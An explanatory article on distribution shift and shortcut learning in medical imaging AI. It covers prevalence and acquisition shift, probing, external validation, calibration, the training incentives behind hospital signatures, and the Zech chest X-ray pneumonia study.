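# Distribution shift in medical AI: spurious correlations and failures across hospitals

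## Distribution shift, spurious correlation and how diagnostic models are tested

A diagnostic neural network takes a medical image and returns a probability that the patient has a given disease. Developers train the network on many thousands of past images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", instead of writing the diagnostic rule themselves. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs match the labels. The trained network often does worse at a hospital that supplied none of those images.

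*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known case, a network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its performance was measured by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random X-ray without it. The AUC was 0.802 on new patients from Mount Sinai, but only 0.717 on X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Random guessing gives 0.5, so the same network's margin over chance was more than a quarter smaller on the NIH X-rays.

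### What can shift

Write x for an image and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of image and label turns up in the data that trained the model. Where the model goes into use, the combinations follow another distribution, Q(x, y). Distribution shift is any difference between the two. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that if P and Q may differ in any way at all, training on P is pointless, because performance on Q can then be as bad as you like. So it matters which part of the distribution has moved. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

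P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the image, and P(x | y) is the probability of the image given the label.

In covariate shift, only the distribution of images changes, so P(x) differs from Q(x), but a given image still warrants the same diagnosis. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists scanners from different manufacturers and different imaging protocols as common causes. Castro and colleagues give the example of a program for outlining brain tumours that is trained on research scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI machine and then used on scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla hospital machines. In theory, a pure covariate shift does no harm to a model that has learned P(y | x) correctly. But a network learns that relation only for the kinds of image in its training data, and its output on other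 kinds is not guaranteed to be correct.

A new scanner may also fail to fit the textbook definition, although *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) still applies it to scanner differences. If the new scanner has lower resolution and blurs away a small lesion, a clean-looking image is weaker evidence of a healthy brain than before, so P(y | x) has changed too. Castro and colleagues therefore treat the image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, and they call changes in the measuring equipment "acquisition shift".

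Prevalence is the share of patients or images in a dataset that have the disease. Under prevalence shift, P(y) changes but the disease looks the same on the images, so P(x | y) does not change. For example, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays are labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. The same grey patch on a lung is more likely to be pneumonia where pneumonia is common, so the correct probability for an image depends on the hospital it comes from. This is the easiest of the shifts to correct. Castro and colleagues note that developers who know the new prevalence can reweight the training examples to match it.

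The relation between image and label can also change, most simply when two hospitals define the disease differently. This may explain part of the prevalence gap above. A program labeled the Mount Sinai X-rays by reading radiologists' reports, and it counted a report as positive if the radiologist had raised pneumonia as a possibility, which is a looser standard than the NIH one. Two identical X-rays could therefore have opposite labels in the two datasets. Processing the images cannot fix this, and Castro and colleagues see little alternative to the tedious work of calibrating the labels or having people relabel some of the data.

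When a model moves between hospitals, several of these changes tend to occur together. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) present a method that distinguishes prevalence shift, covariate shift and mixtures of the two without labels from the new site. They tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They wanted to identify the type of shift because the remedy depends on it, and a hospital that knows only that something has changed can't tell what to do.

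### Shortcuts, and the difference between encoding and reliance

A spurious correlation is a link between some feature of the images and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. When a model relies on such a feature, the feature is called a shortcut. The term "shortcut" also covers features that predict the label at other hospitals but are clinically useless. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post by one of the pneumonia researchers, explains that clinicians everywhere order portable X-rays for patients too sick to leave their beds, so signs of a portable machine probably predict pneumonia at most hospitals. But the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knew that the patient was very sick and wanted to know what was in the lungs.

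*Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) lists shortcuts, changes in prevalence and unstable labels as separate causes of failure across sites that can occur together. A drop in performance therefore does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut, and neither does finding a suspicious feature inside the network.

An image network converts the picture into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and a last layer weights and adds those numbers to produce the prediction. A feature is encoded if a researcher can predict it from the representation, and the model relies on the feature if changing it changes the model's prediction. To check for encoding, researchers usually freeze the network and replace the last layer with a new one, called a probe, which they train to predict, say, the patient's race or the make of scanner from the same numbers.

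Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that a probe can detect a feature in a network that does not use it for diagnosis. On a network trained to find disease in chest X-rays, their probe predicted patients' self-reported race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group. The same kind of probe reached 0.77 to 0.79 on a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 on an untrained network with random weights. Neither of these two networks had been trained to diagnose disease, so neither could have been using race to do it. A successful probe therefore does not show whether a network relies on a feature, although a failed probe is good evidence that it does not.

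Showing that a network relies on a patient's age, and doesn't just encode it, requires an intervention. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) gave chest X-ray networks a second task, predicting the patient's age. They varied the training signal from that task so that the networks encoded age more or less strongly, then checked whether the gap in error rates between younger and older patients changed as well. Among networks that encoded age about equally well (with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years), those trained on age-balanced data had a disparity of 1.6% per decade of life, compared with 47% for those trained on data in which the researchers had exaggerated the link between age and disease.

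Their skin-disease model is the more surprising case, because its tendency to miss more acne in older people probably did not come from an age shortcut. Acne patients in the data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly, but varying the strength of that encoding did not systematically change the gap between age groups. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), summarising earlier work on chest X-rays, notes that removing demographic information from a representation does not guarantee fair predictions.

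A simpler check compares the weights a network uses for different tasks. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) applied it to a network that names the body part in a fetal ultrasound image. A probe could identify the scanner from the network's representation with an AUC of 0.914, but the weights for naming the body part were nearly perpendicular to the weights for naming the scanner, which suggests that the two tasks drew on different information. When the researchers arranged the training data so that each body part came mostly from one scanner, the two sets of weights moved closer together. This is weaker evidence than Brown and colleagues offer, because the researchers did not alter the scanner's traces and measure the effect on the prediction. The method would also miss a shortcut made of several factors combined in a non-linear way. Even a network with no scanner shortcut can fail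 on a new scanner, because the new hardware renders the anatomy differently.

Automated shortcut detectors need the same caution. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) found that three of the detection methods in their toolkit flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none.

### Why an internal test misses what the whole hospital shares

Developers normally divide their labelled images into three sets. The training set determines the network's weights. The tuning set, often called the validation set, guides choices such as when to stop training. Developers use the test set only at the end, to produce the score they publish. Zech and colleagues put 70% of their Mount Sinai and NIH patients in the training set, 10% in the tuning set and 20% in the test set. They split the data by patient rather than by image so that a network could not score well on a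 test X-ray just because it had been trained on other X-rays of the same person.

An internal test evaluates a model on new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. An external test uses data from hospitals that supplied none.

An internal test is good at detecting ordinary overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of particular training images. Those details do not recur in other patients, so the error is low on the training set and high on the test set, and developers who see this gap can stop training earlier. A shortcut produces no such gap. Suppose that every X-ray from the intensive care ward carries the same printed mark, and that many intensive care patients have pneumonia. A random split spreads the mark evenly across the training, tuning and test sets, with the same link to the disease in each, so a network that relies on the mark succeeds on the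 test images for the same reason it succeeded on the training images. A larger internal test set would measure the network's accuracy more precisely, but it would not reveal the shortcut.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had been sorting by position. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the test with the old layout, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.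 Telling these rules apart requires out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source than the training set, rather than in-distribution data, which comes from the same source.

Testing a diagnostic model at another hospital can expose shortcuts, but imperfectly. The test will miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as relying on signs that an image came from a portable machine. A lower external score also doesn't identify the cause of the drop, and Zech and colleagues add that the external score can be higher than the internal one, for instance when the new hospital's labels are cleaner. Still, without an external test, a hospital would have to discover problems after deployment. Castro and colleagues observe that images then arrive without confirmed labels, so the hospital may have no way to measure the decline.

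External tests remain uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (large models pre-trained on broad data) to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

### What the scores measure

A diagnostic network outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who score below it. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing models but of limited use to a doctor interpreting one positive result.

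That doctor needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, and it can outweigh everything else. For example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be tested on 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

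| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 34% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 340 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 306 | 9 |
| False alarms | 66 | 99 |
| PPV | 306 of 372 = 82% | 9 of 108 = 8% |

At the second hospital eleven alarms in twelve are false, and the model is no worse at telling sick from healthy.

The pneumonia study contains a real example. Zech and colleagues also trained a network on the NIH data and set the threshold at each hospital to catch 95% of cases. Specificity was poor at both, 24.7% at NIH and 21.2% at Mount Sinai. The network's AUC was lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH (0.695 against 0.750), but its PPV was much higher (40.1% against 1.5%), so comparing only the PPVs would wrongly suggest that it worked far better at Mount Sinai.

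Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a prediction of 20% have the disease. Prevalence shift disrupts calibration. If the disease looks the same at both hospitals, Bayes' rule implies that the correct odds for a given image change by the ratio of the two hospitals' prevalence odds. An image with a correct probability of 50% at a prevalence of 34% has a correct probability of only about 2% at a prevalence of 1%. A network that still predicts 50% at the second hospital greatly overstates the risk. When Zech and colleagues plotted observed against predicted risk, where a slope of 1 is ideal, the slopes ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH to 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai.

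*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) concludes that developers have to recalibrate a model after a prevalence shift, and that a threshold chosen beforehand may no longer be suitable. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is also misleading here. At 1% prevalence, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Few developers seem to check calibration. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in 10 of their 705 studies.

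Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities but keeps the patients in the same order, so it cannot raise the AUC. Because a change in prevalence alone cannot lower the AUC, the Mount Sinai network's fall from 0.802 to 0.717 must have another cause in the images, the labels, the mix of patients or the features the network had learned to use.

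## Why training rewards features that identify the hospital

When a network learns to recognise the hospital, training has often worked as intended. Medical images tend to carry a hospital signature, meaning any trace of the scanner, staining, labels or processing that reveals their origin. If one hospital has far more sick patients than another, its signature is evidence about the diagnosis, so a network that uses it makes smaller errors on the training data than one that ignores it.

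### What standard training minimises

The technical name for standard training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With data from several hospitals it works as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) describe it in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*: developers pool all the images, ignore where each one came from, and search for the weights θ with the lowest average loss,

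(1/N) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here N is the number of images, f_θ(x_i) is the network's prediction for image i, y_i is that image's label, and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch between the prediction and the label. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. For a sick patient, a predicted 90% probability of disease gives a loss of 0.11, and a predicted 10% gives 2.30.

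Suppose a network cannot tell the images in a group apart, and 67% of them come from sick patients. It has to give them all the same probability q of sickness, so its average loss on the group is −0.67 ln q − 0.33 ln(1 − q). This is lowest when q is 0.67, the actual share of images from sick patients. If the network then finds a feature that splits the group into two parts with different shares, the loss falls further. This is true whether the feature is a shadow on the lung or a mark in the corner of the image, because the loss doesn't depend on why a feature predicts the label.

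Now let the network detect two things, a lung finding and the hospital. If the finding is equally common among sick patients at every hospital, and equally common among healthy ones, Bayes' rule gives

log odds of disease = log prior odds at the hospital + log likelihood ratio of the finding

The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the prior odds come from the disease's prevalence at the hospital. The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the finding among sick patients divided by its frequency among healthy ones. A predictor needs both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio to reach the lowest possible loss. A network whose only input is the image's pixels must use them to identify the hospital in order to get the prior odds.

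### An example with two hospitals

In this invented example, a developer pools 10,000 images from hospital A, where 34% of patients have the disease, with 10,000 from hospital B, where 1% do. A lung finding appears in 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Every image from A carries a small mark that images from B lack.

| Image | Sick | Healthy | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
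| A, finding | 2,720 | 1,320 | 67% |
| A, no finding | 680 | 5,280 | 11% |
| B, finding | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| B, no finding | 20 | 7,920 | 0.3% |

The best predictor ranks a clear image from A above a suspicious one from B because the mark affects the odds of disease more than the finding does. The finding multiplies the odds by 4 when present and divides them by 4 when absent, a 16-fold difference. The prior odds are 34 to 66 at A and 1 to 99 at B, so the mark makes a 51-fold difference.

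Using the mark lowers the average log loss on the pool from 0.35 to 0.26. It also raises the AUC, as long as the test images come from the same pool:

| Predictor | AUC on the pool | AUC at a third hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and mark | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Finding alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mark alone | 0.79 | 0.50 |

A model that used only the mark would do almost as well on the pooled data as one that used only the lungs. But within either hospital the mark is useless, because it is on all of the images or on none, and the predictor that combines the mark and the lungs has an AUC of 0.80 at both A and B. The rise to 0.91 on the pooled data comes entirely from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. An internal test on a random sample of the pooled data would still give 0.91.

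At the third hospital, something that looks like the mark appears on half of the images, whether or not the patient is sick, perhaps because one of its two X-ray rooms has the same equipment as hospital A. A sick patient with the finding but no mark gets a score of 4%, and a healthy patient with the mark and clear lungs gets 11%. The AUC drops to 0.65, well below what the model would have achieved using the finding alone. Zech and colleagues used real X-rays to test the effect of a prevalence gap by varying its size.

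Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove a general version of this. They consider test data in which only the link between the spurious attribute and the label has changed. Each label is as frequent as in training, and images with a given label and attribute look the same as before. They show that the predictor with the lowest possible error on the training distribution can be nearly perfect there and still fail on such test data. They also prove that a predictor is robust to this change if its output does not depend on the spurious attribute among patients with the same label. The predictor that uses only the finding meets that condition, so its AUC stays at 0.80.

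Trained networks can rely on a feature that is only incidentally linked to the label. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six networks to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities in which hair colour was linked to gender. Average accuracy was 99.1% on new photographs with the same link and 28.3% on photographs with a different link. Guessing would have given 50%, so the networks were relying on hair colour even when the faces indicated otherwise. The researchers built this link into the data, and the links between real hospitals and diagnoses are usually weaker.

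### More images, or more hospitals

With 20 million images instead of 20,000, and the same mix of hospitals, the percentages in the first table would not change. A larger sample makes the estimates more precise, but the relation they measure is still misleading. The proof by Yi and colleagues already allows for unlimited data, because it concerns the full distribution rather than a sample. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observe that, in practice, collecting more data seldom removes shortcut opportunities, because large and varied datasets have systematic biases too.

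Adding a second hospital can create the shortcut. If the developer had trained on hospital A alone, the mark would have been on every image and could not have helped the model separate sick patients from healthy ones. It became informative only when the developer added images without it, nearly all from healthy patients.

*When More is Less* (2023) reports how often this kind of harm occurs with real chest X-rays. The study used four public datasets and nine labels to compare models trained on one hospital's data with models trained on two. It tested them on both hospitals and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group of patients the model handles worst. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 43% of settings, which is surprising because the additional data made the training set more like the test set. In the other 57%, the second hospital did no harm by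 this measure, so the result is a reason to check the effect of an additional dataset, not to train on only one hospital.

Developers can balance the data so that the disease is equally common in the images from each hospital. The prior odds are then equal, and the hospital term no longer helps to predict the label. *When More is Less* found that balancing improved performance in some cases but was not reliably effective. Balancing can also waste data. In the invented example, hospital B has only 100 sick patients, so to reach 34% prevalence there the developer would have to discard all but 294 of its 10,000 images. Giving the 100 sick patients more weight avoids this waste, but makes the model depend heavily on how those patients' images happen to look.

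### When the hospital is legitimate evidence

Using the hospital can make predictions more accurate. In the example, a patient with the finding has a 67% chance of being sick at A and a 4% chance at B. A predictor that ignores the hospital and is trained on the pooled data gives both patients 46%, because 2,800 of the 6,100 patients with the finding are sick. That is too low at A and almost twelve times the true chance at B. Even the odd-looking ranking, which puts an 11% risk above a 4% risk, makes sense if A and B share a queue of images waiting for a radiologist and want the most likely cases read first.

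Whether identifying the hospital is useful depends on whether the model will stay at hospitals where the disease's prevalence is known, and on what the doctor wants from it. A doctor at B who wants to know whether an X-ray looks suspicious gets a low score mainly because of where she works. If she also allows for how rare the disease is among her patients, she counts its rarity twice. The prevalence in the training labels may also partly reflect a loose labelling standard, like the one at Mount Sinai. In that case, a network that raises the scores of that hospital's images learns its labelling habit as well as how common the disease is there.

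A cleaner arrangement, based on the log-odds formula, would have the image model supply only the likelihood ratio and each hospital supply its own prior odds. At a new hospital with a prevalence of 10%, the finding raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%, without relying on any mark. When a network has learned the prior odds from the pixels, nobody can replace them with the local figure. Separating the terms is harder in practice because the finding may not look equally clear on every hospital's equipment, and then the likelihood ratio needs a local correction too.

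### Simplicity bias

In the two-hospital example, the finding is an imperfect sign, so the mark adds information that the lungs do not provide. But networks also rely on shortcuts in tasks where the real signal would be enough. In those cases, the objective alone cannot explain why they use the shortcut.

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules before complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests how strong this bias is. It measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the two classes as well as that feature allows. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in five bands needs four. The researchers built artificial data with 50 features,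 one of the one-piece type and the rest banded, each sufficient to classify every example correctly.

The trained networks used only the single-cut feature. Shuffling its values among the examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all of the banded features at once made no difference. The same networks were able to learn the banded features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the single-cut feature. The result held with 249 banded features and one single-cut feature.

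Another version of the test used pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, and zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In a further experiment, the simple feature was right for only 95% of examples, while each banded feature was right for all of them. The networks could have learned to use the banded features, which would have met the training objective better, but they still relied on the simple feature and their test accuracy was about 95%. Trying different learning rates and other training settings did not help. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, also did not remove the reliance on simple features in the team's datasets.

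Geirhos and colleagues compare this with the linguists' principle of least effort, and add that how easy a solution is to learn depends on the network's design, the data, the loss and the optimisation procedure. Their star-and-moon network could sort by position because each of its units was connected to every pixel. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the image. They also point out that the log loss does little to drive further learning once a network has found one simple predictor that works.

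Networks may well learn hospital marks because they are simpler than signs of pneumonia, since a printed marker looks much the same on every X-ray and pneumonia does not. But Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are simple, and it is unclear how to count the straight pieces needed for a scanner's noise pattern or a patch of infected lung. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because there was no rigorous general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias under it, but only for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much smaller than diagnostic ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that the bias can also widen the gap in performance between groups when one group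 is more complex for the model than the other, even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation either. Nagarajan and colleagues made their tasks as easy as they could, with real features that predict the label perfectly and classes that a straight boundary can separate. The spurious feature takes only two values and is right less often than the real ones, so a classifier has no obvious reason to use it. In their running example, most of the cows pictured stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, with a minority the other way round. They found two reasons why a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, still uses the background.

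They call the first a geometric skew. If a straight boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting weights in small steps) moves gradually towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still get every example right by a margin of at least 1. On images of handwritten digits, the researchers observed that these weights have to grow as the training set grows, probably because a larger set contains more examples that are hard to classify.

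There are then two ways to classify the cows and camels. A classifier can use shape for all of the pictures, which takes weights of total size ‖w_all‖. Or it can let the background deal with the majority and use shape only to get the minority right. The minority is a much smaller set, so the weights on shape can be smaller, of size ‖w_min‖. The second way is cheaper overall, so the max-margin classifier gives the background some weight. If the background feature is +1 or −1, its weight w_sp satisfies

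1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖ / ‖w_min‖ − 1

If ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖ is 0.04, for example, then w_sp is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand changes the picture's score by twice w_sp, or at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify a picture the model had classified correctly by a margin of 1.

The statistical skew arises because training stops after a limited time. At the start, the loss is about the same for every example, so the first steps change each weight according to how well its feature agrees with the label on average. If the background matches the label in a share p of the pictures, its weight changes in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9 and zero when p is 0.5. In the two-hospital pool, the mark matches the diagnosis in 13,300 of 20,000 images, so p is 0.665 and 2p − 1 is 0.33. Later steps would remove this weight if shape is sufficient to predict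 the label, but by then the loss is small and so are the steps. The influence of the background relative to shape shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving the influence that remains at t = 1,000 would require training until t = 1,000,000.

To test the effect of statistical skew alone in neural networks, the researchers built a training set with two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Exact duplicates do not change the geometry, so any additional reliance on the spurious feature had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable to changes in the feature, both on handwritten digits and on small photographs of objects.

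The theorems apply only to linear classifiers, and the researchers observed the growth of the weights but did not explain it. They also prove that such a classifier does not rely on the spurious feature in these easy tasks if both skews are absent. They expect deep networks to fail in additional ways on harder tasks, and doubt that a single remedy will fix all the failures. Diagnosis is one of the harder tasks, because the signs of disease on an image are rarely enough to make the diagnosis certain. The incentive in the two-hospital example therefore acts in addition to both skews.

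### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two networks trained in the same way often fail differently at a new hospital, so the data do not force a shortcut on every network. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on the internal test. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed (the number that determines the network's starting weights), then determine which of these models the developer gets.

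Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate and how long a patient stays infectious. Early case counts show only how fast the epidemic is growing, and many pairs of values produce the same growth. These pairs fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

The medical test used a network that detects diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs from the United States and India. The researchers trained it ten times, changing only the random starting weights for the final stage of training, and tested all ten versions on a type of camera that had supplied no training images. The versions' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set (one-sided p = 0.007). Two versions had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new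 one. A developer with only the internal test results would have had no grounds for choosing between them.

A similar experiment with ten versions of a skin-disease network gave weaker results. Accuracy varied between versions for some skin types, but the variation looked larger than chance for only one of them, type IV on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale (p = 0.03), and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. They found broader evidence in genetics, where they built 1,000 scores that predict eye pressure from a person's genes, each using a different choice among genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The scores performed about equally well on British participants, and their performance there was only weakly correlated with their performance on non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135).

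The retinal result rests on 287 images from one new type of camera. It shows that the ten versions differ but not which features they use, so it doesn't establish that any of them had learned a shortcut. Still, underspecification is more hopeful than the two-hospital example, where every predictor that reaches the lowest loss must use the mark. If several models do equally well on the internal test, one of them may also do well elsewhere, and the developer can look for it with further tests. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such stress tests, and think that requiring the right behaviour need not reduce accuracy on the internal test.

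### Feature contamination, a rival account

Apart from underspecification, the explanations so far begin with a feature that predicts the label in the training data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that a network can also fail on new data because of features that never predicted the label.

The argument depends on how a common type of artificial neuron works. The neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero, and the current image does not change its weights (apart from a slight shrinkage that many training procedures apply to all weights). During training, many neurons come to respond to only one class. Suppose a neuron responds only to sick patients, and all the images have the same greyish tint from the scanner. Each sick patient's image pushes the neuron's weights towards everything in the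 image, including the tint. The healthy patients' images would push the weights away from the tint by the same amount, but the neuron outputs zero for them, so this does not happen. The tint therefore builds up in the weights even though it is equally common in sick and healthy patients. If a new scanner changes the tint, the weighted sum falls and the neuron also responds less strongly to the disease.

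Zhang and colleagues prove that the background accumulates in a network with one hidden layer trained on artificial data, even though the background is independent of the label and the real features are sufficient to predict it. The network's error becomes very small on data like the training data but stays large when the background shifts. In a linear network, the updates from the two classes cancel, so the background does not accumulate.

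Zhang and colleagues also offer evidence from large networks. They started with image models that stay accurate on new kinds of pictures, such as CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on a huge collection of captioned images. They then trained new models of the same design to reproduce the originals' internal representations. These copies performed about as well as the originals on familiar data. On five sets of unfamiliar pictures based on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the copies closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary models and the originals. Any spurious correlation in the original's representation should affect the copy in much the same way, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the difference. This is a good argument against spurious correlation as the only cause, but a less direct one for contamination, since another weakness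 of the copying process could also appear only on unfamiliar pictures.

Nagarajan and colleagues had interpreted a similar case differently. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs in pictures that were mostly bluish and occasionally greenish, with no link between colour and animal. Accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more when all the test pictures were greenish. They traced this to a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the label and the difference between two colour channels. So a feature that seems unrelated to the label may in fact be related to it, and an experiment on real images cannot easily rule that out. The proof by Zhang and colleagues does rule it out, but only for a small network, two classes and a drastic shift in which all the background features change sign.

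The dispute affects what a developer should do about hospital signatures. If the correlation between hospital and label is the only cause, balancing the label's prevalence across hospitals solves the problem. If contamination also occurs, a network can learn a scanner's visual characteristics even from balanced data, or from a single hospital where every patient was scanned on the same machine. Changing the training objective would then not be enough by itself, because the problem is in how the network learns. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting weight changes to directions that correspond to real features, but no one yet knows how to find those directions without knowing the features in advance. They also conjecture that pre-training on very diverse data helps by leaving background features in the representation in a form that no longer interferes with the real ones. They have preliminary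 evidence for this but no proof.

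## Pneumonia on chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues studied 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia was about thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the other two collections, which is close to the gap between the two invented hospitals.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
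|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays with pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Who or what labelled the reports | A program with handwritten rules | A program trained on hand-labelled reports | Human curators |

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. NIH does not report its proportions of inpatients and outpatients, but the researchers think it includes many outpatients too.

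Zech and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network with about seven million weights. CheXNet, a 2017 network whose developers claimed that it detected pneumonia at the level of a radiologist, had the same design, and its published scores came from NIH images alone. Zech and colleagues took a version of DenseNet-121 pre-trained on ImageNet photographs and trained it further on X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each network's AUC on each set of test images.

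| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The researchers compared a network's internal score with its score at an outside hospital in five cases. The score dropped significantly in three: the NIH network at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai network at NIH (both p < 0.001), and the pooled network at Indiana (p = 0.001). The two single-hospital networks also scored lower at Indiana than internally, but chance could explain those differences (p = 0.58 and 0.27).

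Comparing scores within a column keeps the patients and labels the same. At Mount Sinai, the NIH network's AUC was 0.107 lower than the local network's. At NIH, the Mount Sinai network's AUC was only 0.033 lower than the local network's, although it had dropped by 0.085 between the two hospitals. Much of that drop therefore has little to do with the network having been trained elsewhere, since the local network did not rank NIH's patients very well either. However, the local network was trained on fewer than 1,000 pneumonia images, and a better one might score above 0.750.

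### What the hospital alone predicts

The pooled network's AUC of 0.931 is by far the highest in the table, but it is much less impressive next to a control that Zech and colleagues added after outside reviewers read the analysis. The control is a trivial model that ignores the image and assigns every patient the average pneumonia rate at their hospital. Its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.861, higher than the Mount Sinai network achieved on its own patients from their X-rays.

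This figure follows from where the X-rays come from. In the full data, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it come from NIH. If a model gives every Mount Sinai X-ray one score and every NIH X-ray a lower one, its AUC is the average of these two shares (with ties counted as half), or about 0.86.

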